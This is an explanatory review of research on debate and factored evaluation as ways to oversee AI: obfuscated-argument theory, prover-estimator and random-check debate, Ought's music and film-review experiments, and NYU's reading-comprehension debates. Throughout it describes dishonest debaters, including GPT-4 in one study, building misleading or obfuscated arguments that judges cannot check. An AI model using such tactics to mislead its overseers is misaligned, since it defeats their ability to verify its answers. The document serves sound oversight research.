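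At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the two sides barely disagreed, with the largest gap between roughly 100% and 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, if the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9% and the liar gives it 96%, the judge must be at least 98.9% sure of the claim for the honest debater to score higher. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect that much confidence from a judge. In an honest argument about another puzzle, "Three bergs", they found a question on which the honest debater would probably lose. The debater would have to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air, to repair the argument.

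They looked for features that might distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones. A liar's argument doesn't match the reasoning that led anyone to a belief, but an honest expert's may not either. The expert may have reached the answer by intuition and shortcuts, and then has to replace these with many explicit steps for a layperson. Many honest arguments are also as long as dishonest ones and, like them, depend on every step being right.

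One reply is that the honest debater should instead debate whether the liar's argument is of this kind. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow this, since debaters can choose to argue about which answer is better overall. They regard it as the obvious next step, but doubt that it would always work. A physicist may distrust an argument because, after many similar problems, the approach feels as if it will get messy. The feeling may be right, but the physicist can't easily turn it into steps that a judge can check. The liar only needs the judge to see nothing suspicious in the argument.

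### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorems that made debate look powerful, PSPACE for the basic game and NEXP with cross-examination, assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AI systems to have this. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's internal concepts would make up for the lack of it. The model would use them to solve a problem whose full explanation in human terms was astronomically long, then explain only the parts that its opponent disputed. They came to see this as too optimistic, because the concepts that help a model find an answer may not help it find the flaw in an argument built from different concepts.

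Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. For a question in MA, someone can write out a proof of polynomial length, and a judge who can flip coins can check it quickly with little risk of error. The debaters can therefore establish only what they have the computation to spell out, though their arguments may still be too long for an unaided person to follow.

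*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) later gave a more precise theory of this limited kind of debate. The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so they lose the advantage of unpacking only the disputed parts.

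Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check. An expert is often right to be 90% confident in an answer, yet can't write down in a reasonable time an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. Debate works much better for knowledge that people can set out step by step than for knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many cases, which is how a trained model acquires much of its knowledge.

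This is why Barnes and Christiano expected to learn more from machine-learning experiments or theory than from further human trials. They thought researchers could look either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data. They were already thinking about the second option through a proposal called "learning the prior", in which a model helps people write down the background assumptions that best explain the data. Experiments with human debaters can reveal little about that option, since nobody can retrain a physicist's intuition on different data and see how it changes. Human trials might also understate the danger of obfuscated arguments, because AI systems may be better than people at building them.

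### Asking for probabilities

In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate would need. The following month, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake.

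One debater, Alice, is the prover. She answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims. The other, Bob, is the estimator, and only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. Alice then picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that claim, Bob gives new probabilities, and Alice gains points if they imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she said. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also receives some points at the start, and can expect more of them the more Bob agrees with her original answer.

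Suppose Alice's answer is false and rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and still reject Alice's answer, because one of the ten must be false. Say the next round is the last, and Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high does no better. This format requires Alice to show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, which she can't do, whereas in the older format Bob loses if he can't find the mistake.

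Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only somewhat more computation than hers and under which she gains almost nothing by lying, on average over many questions. But the proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly consulting the correct answers, so it shows only that such a strategy exists, and training would still have to find it. The bound on Bob's computation also grows steeply with the number of claims per round, q, because it contains the factor q·2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits her argument into a few claims at a time.

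The larger problem is that Bob can also spread small doubts over an honest prover's correct argument. If the argument depends on every claim, these doubts add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

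Suppose 400 of 600 studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. About 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To cast full doubt on the conclusion, Bob has to give each supporting study about a 25% chance of being wrong, which is a large error for Alice to expose. Here ρ is about 4. For a 70-step proof that fails if any step fails, ρ is 70, and Bob has to give each step only about a 1.4% chance of being wrong.

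A correct argument that isn't stable may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell unstable arguments that are correct from those that aren't. Alice can use a stable argument for the same answer if she can find one. Otherwise, the judge is protected from the obfuscated argument but also loses the honest one that looks like it. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the method, Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

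The first version of the paper also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### Random checks, and the limit on them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler game that does without the probabilities. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

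If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, but at most half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support her. Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of these if he chooses at random from the papers she counts. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false claim could change whether she has a majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error.

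This game works for exactly the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is the best policy on each question, not just on average. But Bob has to pick a false claim at every level, so his chance of catching Alice in a debate with d levels may be as low as 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, and he would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her. This is still far less work than checking the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 branches at each split.

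Li and colleagues also prove that no method, including a cleverer debate format, can do substantially better on such a tree if the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask. This fits Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that a judge can trust an argument only if random searching would find its flaws, because the argument is either small or robust enough to survive a few errors. Li and colleagues add an exact measure of that robustness.

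Another recent result sounds more hopeful, but it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate a human judge has to read. In the basic method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the two results it depends on. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step and 3 more to check it. More generally, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the amount a judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. However, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little human input would be enough when he can't.

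None of these papers reports an experiment with people, and nobody seems to have published a human trial of prover-estimator debate or of the random-checking game. The prover-estimator paper's advice on experiments is about training language models. A human trial of prover-estimator debate would need estimators who can give consistent probabilities for many connected claims, including claims they don't know how to check.

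## Ought's experiments on dividing judgement among many people

In OpenAI's debates, one judge read the whole exchange, under rules meant to leave the judge a question small enough to decide. In experiments between 2018 and 2020, Ought tried to do without a person who sees the whole task. Many people each worked on one small piece, usually knowing little about the rest.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of the project, starts with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts or do some calculations, but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. You can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers at once. Together they add 25 hours of thinking. If each copy has 100 copies too, the next level adds 2,500 hours. Factored cognition means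 splitting hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought wanted to know which problems people could solve this way.

The answer matters for iterated distillation and amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano had proposed. People do small tasks that need little context, and a model learns to imitate them. Many copies of the model then work together on problems too large for one person. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, later wrote that he should have been more precise about the term "factored cognition". He considers it a research question and not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if people can split up any problem, researchers still need a way to use that ability to train a system they can trust.

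### From producing answers to checking them

At first, participants split up the work of producing an answer. In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or break it into subquestions for the others.

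One person can answer such an SAT question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and more time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of factored cognition. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write.

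In another experiment, people worked one after another on Project Euler puzzles, which require both mathematics and programming. Each person had ten minutes and then left notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and solved four. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it was hard to tell how many of the failures came from splitting the work.

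In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants split up the work of producing answers to having them split up the work of evaluating answers. In the earlier experiments, participants asked "What are all of the nouns in this sentence?" had to produce the list. In factored evaluation, they see two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and choose the better one. If the choice is too hard to make directly, they ask easier subquestions, and other people judge the answers to those.

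Ought explained the change in an October 2019 progress update. If experts or trained models can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of small pieces, provided someone can tell which answers are good. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

Another reason was that any interesting task required a huge tree of subquestions. Ought had tried to shrink the trees with "oracles", participants who knew all the background and had no time limit. The oracles answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and the other participants answered the rest. Someone then has to decide which parts of the tree to examine. One option is to give that choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a case where splitting fails. An experiment with such an adversary is close to factored evaluation.

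Ought was also thinking about training. A model can copy a demonstration, but the demonstration alone isn't enough to tell whether a slightly different result is better or worse. A judge's choice between two answers can serve directly as a reward.

### The game with a music review

Ought turned factored evaluation into a game about a text. A typical question was what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts had read the review, and each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge had to pick the honest answer but could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, so they could not read the full review.

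The experts could say anything about the review, but they could not misquote it or misstate where a quote came from. These verified quotes were the only thing the judge could be sure of, like the revealed pixels in OpenAI's game with pictures of cats and dogs.

Before choosing, the judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, again with one honest answer and one dishonest answer. A new judge then chose between the two answers under the same rules and could ask up to six more questions, each of which went to another judge. Eventually, judges had to reach questions they could decide without asking anything.

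Ought described how judges might divide the work in the game about Project Habakkuk, the aircraft carrier made of ice. The first judge asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about the argument's strength and the experts' answers to it, and asks further questions. Eventually a judge faces a choice that requires only a little local information, such as whether a quoted sentence supports a claim.

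This can take a lot of work. If every judge uses all six questions, the first level has 6 subquestions and the second has 36, for a total of 42. A third level adds 216.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably even for reading comprehension. It had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts simply by trying to win. They found some tactics, but many worked only with the particular rules and the Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work for open-ended questions.

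One participant's method split each answer into separate claims and had the experts give evidence for each. Another had the experts estimate how likely each answer was to be the better one and identify which parts of each were likely to mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always start by asking the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. Ought thought all of these strategies were promising but none was sufficient. It concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to work on the problem intensively.

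Single mistakes also did too much damage. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and chose the wrong answer. The judge one level up then relied on that answer, so the malicious expert could win because of the mistake rather than the quality of the arguments. Ought therefore planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote.

If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But voting triples the work, and it helps much less if all three fall for the same misleading answer, as the malicious expert intends.

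The trees of questions were already too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for over two months. They had asked 42 subquestions, only enough to fill two levels if each question had six subquestions, and the top question was still unanswered. Ought couldn't tell from an unfinished tree whether a way of questioning leads to the right answer, so it couldn't compare strategies either.

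To deal with this, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore only one path down the tree, and each yields to the other's answer everywhere else. With six questions per judge and four levels, a full tree has 1,554 subquestions, while a single path has four. OpenAI's rules for physics debates similarly saved work by having debaters pursue one objection per round.

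A single path is enough if the honest expert knows where the lie is. Someone who has a short music review in front of them can often find the lie, but with an obfuscated argument, the honest expert wouldn't know which path to choose. Ought gave no success rates for the game, with or without this rule. It decided to develop strategies itself and test them first on trees with a single layer of questions.

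### Claim trees about film reviews

In its next experiment, Ought replaced the live questioning with arguments that experts wrote in advance. Some players had already suggested a similar change to the Pitchfork game, with the experts giving a complete argument in a standard format before anyone checked it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues.

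An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree by supporting the root claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A different expert added rebuttals to each step, for true and false claims alike, using only quotes from the review. A rebuttal might show, for example, that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

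Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, Ought split the work among judges, none of whom saw the whole review. Some judges saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and said how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with quotes for and against it, and said how likely the subclaim was.

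The experts wrote 51 trees, and Ought mainly analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. It collected 2,722 judgements on those trees. The root claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. The depth-2 versions had 4.2 steps on average, with seven or eight judgements per step.

### From judgements to a verdict

Ought needed a rule for turning several people's percentages into a verdict on each step, and the verdicts on all the steps into a verdict on the root claim. One of its example claims is that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Suppose the expert supports this with two subclaims, that the reviewer admires the heroine's independence and that the reviewer enjoys the film's mockery of her old-fashioned husband. The tree then has three steps. Say four people judge each step as follows (the numbers and subclaims are invented):

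| Step | Judgements | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the subclaims support the root claim? | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 67.5% | 60.3% |
| Do the quotes support the first subclaim? | 55%, 75%, 80%, 95% | 70% | 55.6% |
| Do the quotes support the second subclaim? | 30%, 50%, 80%, 90% | 45% | 30.6% |

Ought combined the judgements on a step by taking a percentile. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges than an average does. With four judgements, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest. For the last step, the two lowest judgements were 30% and 50%, so the 25th percentile was 45%.

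Ought then compared this number with a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the first two steps pass and the last one fails, although its average is 62.5%. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, one failed step rejects the whole tree, so the root claim counts as false.

With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, all three steps pass and the same claim counts as true, although the judges gave the same answers in both cases.

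The weakest-link rule makes it easier to catch a false claim, because judges only have to notice one bad step. But it also rejects a true claim if judges wrongly reject any one of its steps. If each sound step has an 85% chance of passing, and the steps are independent, a true claim with four steps has only a 52% chance of being accepted.

### What the judges got right

Ought measured the results in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were actually true. Recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims, true and false, that ended up with the correct verdict. Ought cared most about precision, because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%:

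| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees.)

At depth 0, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51. Any success at the other depths therefore had to come from the evidence rather than general knowledge about films.

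The depth-2 figures look good for a group in which nobody read the review, but Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, to find what would have worked best on these particular trees. Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 fell to 0.60, recall was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, recall 0.25 and accuracy 0.55. Accepting every claim without reading anything would have given a precision of 0.49.

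The precision of 0.91 is also based on only eleven accepted claims. If the judges had accepted one more false claim, the precision would have been 0.83.

The best setting for depth 2 was very strict, despite its low threshold. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgements is almost the same as the lowest one. A typical tree had about 32 judgements, so it passed only if practically none of them was below 23%. One sceptical judge could therefore make a true claim fail, which helps explain why 14 of the 24 true claims did.

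The strict rule helped because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average judgement was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim, so averaging would have let through more false claims.

The evidence that judges could spot bad steps is somewhat better. Ought took the 25th percentile for every step and looked at the lowest value in each tree. It was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims and in only one of the trees with true ones. But in the other 16 trees with false claims, no step looked clearly bad to the judges.

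Ought said the experiment also could not establish whether depth 2, which divided the judgement further, was better than depth 1. The comparison was slightly unfair because the judges saw different amounts of text. A depth-1 judge saw up to 400 characters of quotes. A judge who decided whether the subclaims supported the root claim saw up to 600 characters, although some of these were standard wording that added no information. Ought hoped that splitting would let people check arguments about whole books, which requires deeper trees to do better than shallow ones.

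### Evidence that wasn't there

To find out why judges made mistakes, Ought reviewed the errors at depth 2 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims that passed (one more than its precision figure implies) and twelve true claims that failed.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these showed that the excitement was about politics, although together they seem to prove the claim. The reviewer was excited about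 the film's artistic treatment of history.

The second expert could see this but couldn't tell the judges, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the expert couldn't quote something the reviewer hadn't written. The honest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates faced a similar problem when a liar arranged true statements in a misleading way, but they could object in their own words.

Sometimes contrary evidence existed but was too spread out to fit in a rebuttal, which could be only about 200 characters long, while a whole review might have 5,000. One expert claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer's descriptions of "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college, but they were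 hard to compress into one short quote.

According to Ought, a claim of this kind might look more than 60% likely to be true given only the quote, but less than 10% likely given the quote and the whole review. A judge who sees only the quote can reason well and still believe the claim. More judges, or more careful ones, would make the same mistake, so pooling their answers wouldn't correct it.

Ought also thought that eight of the nine false claims had passed partly because individual steps were too complicated. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or work out how a quote and a rebuttal related to each other, which dividing the work was supposed to spare them. In three cases, ambiguous or figurative language made the evidence hard to judge, and in two the rebuttals were poorly chosen.

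True claims failed for different reasons. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect and hard to fit into a small tree. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no single sentence conveys their combined effect. Ought expected larger trees to help, but this kind of understanding is also the most likely to be lost when a text is split into quotes.

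Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures. In five, the truth of the root claim was ambiguous, and three of the false claims that passed were "not necessarily false". So in 8 of the 21 errors, the judges may have disagreed with a ground truth that was in doubt.

Ought proposed several changes that it had not tried. The second expert could write rebuttals as claims, with their own supporting quotes and rebuttals. Steps could be simpler, judges could be better trained, and several people could review each root claim before anyone built a tree on it.

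### Ought's own criticisms

The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. Each wrote both a claim and the tree defending it, with instructions to choose claims that depth-2 trees could support best. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees leave no room for longer chains of inference. Ought therefore didn't believe its results applied to a broad range of claims.

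The experts may also have been worse at defending false claims than true ones. In that case, a more skilled liar would have got more false claims past the judges. Ought suggested that later researchers check for this. The false arguments were also far too small to test the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had stopped the OpenAI team. Judges can look at every step in a tree of four or five, but in an obfuscated argument the error is hidden among hundreds or thousands of steps.

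Ought also listed several flaws in how it collected the judgements. Some steps had more judgements than others, the instructions changed slightly, and many participants judged more than one step of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid the last problem when assigning work, and discarded judgements from people who said that earlier steps had influenced them. The judges disagreed widely, which suggested that they had not understood the task clearly enough, and Ought thought it might be better to start with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

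### What Ought did next

Ought planned experiments with larger trees and longer texts but did not publish another of this kind. In a post introducing its next project, it later wrote that it had wrapped up factored evaluation at the end of 2019, before the film-review results came out. Ought's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, has no later results from human participants. Evans (2020) shared the film-review study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In a comment on that post, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update. He found the experiments not very conclusive and asked what ending them implied about alignment methods that rely on splitting up thought.

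Ought had never said that the experiments refuted the idea. In October 2020, its article *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among the "yet unproven" approaches that might help machines reason better than people. The article was about Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and later became an assistant for finding and summarising research papers.

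Stuhlmüller described Elicit as the natural continuation of the experiments with people, because language models could now do the small tasks. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought gave the example of checking whether a study was double-blind. The system breaks this question into smaller ones until a model only has to say whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. The following month, Ought released a software library and a tutorial for writing such programs. Elicit later became an independent company with $9 million in venture funding.

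A product like Elicit can show that splitting a task into pieces is useful, which the SAT sessions left uncertain. It doesn't test whether a group of judges can resist a dishonest expert, because Elicit has no expert assigned to convince them of a false answer.

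## Controlled studies with human debaters and hidden texts

Ought's film-review study analysed 49 arguments, all made by Ought employees. To measure whether debate helps a judge, researchers needed many more questions with known answers, and debaters from outside the project. A group at New York University (NYU) took its questions from a dataset it had built for testing language models.

### The QuALITY questions

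For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them old science fiction stories. A story is about 5,000 words long and takes about 20 minutes to read. The question writers read each text in full and earned a bonus for questions that people couldn't answer by skimming.

To find the hard questions, five people each searched the text for 40 seconds and then had five seconds to choose one of four answers. Other people read the whole text and answered without a time limit. About half of the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. Three new readers then answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, and their majority vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of all the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

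This gave experimenters a ready-made knowledge gap, and each new story turned the same person back into a non-expert.

### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, began with a simple form of debate that had one argument for each answer. They reduced each question to the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. For each answer, one of 14 experienced freelance writers wrote an argument of up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotes from the story. The writers didn't see each other's arguments. They earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

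The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotes for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotes and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with the quotes and the arguments, so the quotes helped but adding the arguments did not help further. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions.

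The judges may have ignored the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had, some from the start and others after being misled. But these judges were no more or less accurate than the rest. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although the arguments for correct answers weren't longer than those for wrong ones.

Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer responded to the other. Sam Bowman, who led the group, called the study very slight evidence that debate is hard to use in practice in his 2022 post *A Small Negative Result on Debate*. Paul Christiano commented that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions, and that it would significantly change his view of debate if they couldn't. Beth Barnes was more doubtful. Her team had tried debates about long texts and found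 that people often can't say which words gave them the impression that a story implies something, which leaves an honest debater with little to show the judge.

The group next tried adding a reply. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with quotes. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot. Each judge had up to five minutes to make a judgement after the first arguments, and up to five more after the replies. Judges could also decline to answer, which on average paid better if they were less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%.

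The results after the replies were:

| Worth answering if at least | Judges saw | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | story, quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | story and quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | story, quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

With the weaker incentive to decline, judges who saw arguments made slightly more mistakes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the stronger incentive there was practically no difference.

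Poor writing doesn't explain this. The researchers rated the arguments and replies for a sample of stories on a ten-point scale, where ten meant they couldn't think of a better one. Average ratings were between 7.1 and 7.9, and those for correct answers were only slightly higher. Most replies also clearly addressed the opposing argument. The researchers suspected that the questions were part of the problem. Some are about matters such as a story's mood, where both answers are defensible and one is only somewhat better, so the honest side has no lie to expose.

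After this second result, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" or with so little time and discussion. The group's next study used the same task but changed almost everything else.

### Debates that last as long as the judge wants

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and they recruited people who were good at arguing. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Everyone both debated and judged, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. The questions came from QuALITY's hard set, and the researchers left out any that were answerable from a sentence or two of the story.

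A debate begins with the judge stating how likely each answer is. The two debaters then write opening statements at the same time and take turns after that. Each turn can be up to 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotes. The software highlights verified quotes, which serve the same purpose as in Ought's game with music reviews. After each round, the judge can ask questions, gives new probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round. The judge sees neither debater's latest speech until both have finished, because liars tended to take longer to write.

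The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% loses 0.15 points, one who gives it 50% loses 1, and one who gives it 10% loses 3.32. Participants were paid by the hour, so the scores only determined places on a leaderboard.

One question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater said Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the dishonest debater said he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and after the first round the judge thought this answer 70% likely. The honest debater then quoted a later passage, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from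 the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge, who had asked both sides for context, noticed that this evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater hadn't disputed it, and finished 99% confident in the correct answer. Another judge, who heard only a single consultant defending the wrong answer with the same line about disturbances, got the question wrong.

Consultants had 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 for quotes, so a judge could see as much text per round as in a debate. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in the experts' place. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the numbers of sessions:

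| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | 95% interval | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 78–89% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 64–82% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 68–86% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 70–88% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The data fit a true gap between about zero and 21 points. If one more of the 154 debates had ended with the wrong answer, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The sessions also weren't independent, because each story supplied nearly three debates on average and the same few people judged them all. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

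The researchers also didn't randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy over the whole period. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, after some participants had changed. By then the judges had more practice in general, but less practice at questioning a lone consultant than at following a debate. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was larger.

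Debates were also shorter. Michael and colleagues put them at 68% of the length of consultancies, but that is the ratio of the average numbers of rounds, and debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, a difference of only 11%. The difference in quoted text is larger. Debaters revealed 3.5% of a story on average and consultants 5.8%. Debaters can quote less because an opponent's failure to object is itself some evidence that a claim is true, whereas a consultant has to back up almost every claim with quotes.

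In every format except human debate, judges scored lower on average than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges in those three formats were right about three-quarters of the time or more, but they lost points for the extra rounds and for being too confident when they were wrong.

Judges' confidence matters as well as their accuracy, because a supervisor who knows when not to trust a verdict can look for more evidence. The study sorted final judgements into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between how sure the judges were and how often they were right. The average gap was 11 percentage points for human debate and 17 for human consultancy. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

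### How judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues labelled each mistake with its causes, often several. Their percentages work out to 24 mistakes in debates and 25 in consultancies, so each cause below is based on only a few cases.

In 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in seven the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. Judges stopped too early in eight. Six of these ended after one round, before either debater had responded to the other, and in the other two the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. In two debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. Unlike in OpenAI's physics debates, the rules didn't require judges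 to rule against a debater caught in a lie, because human debaters sometimes misread the story.

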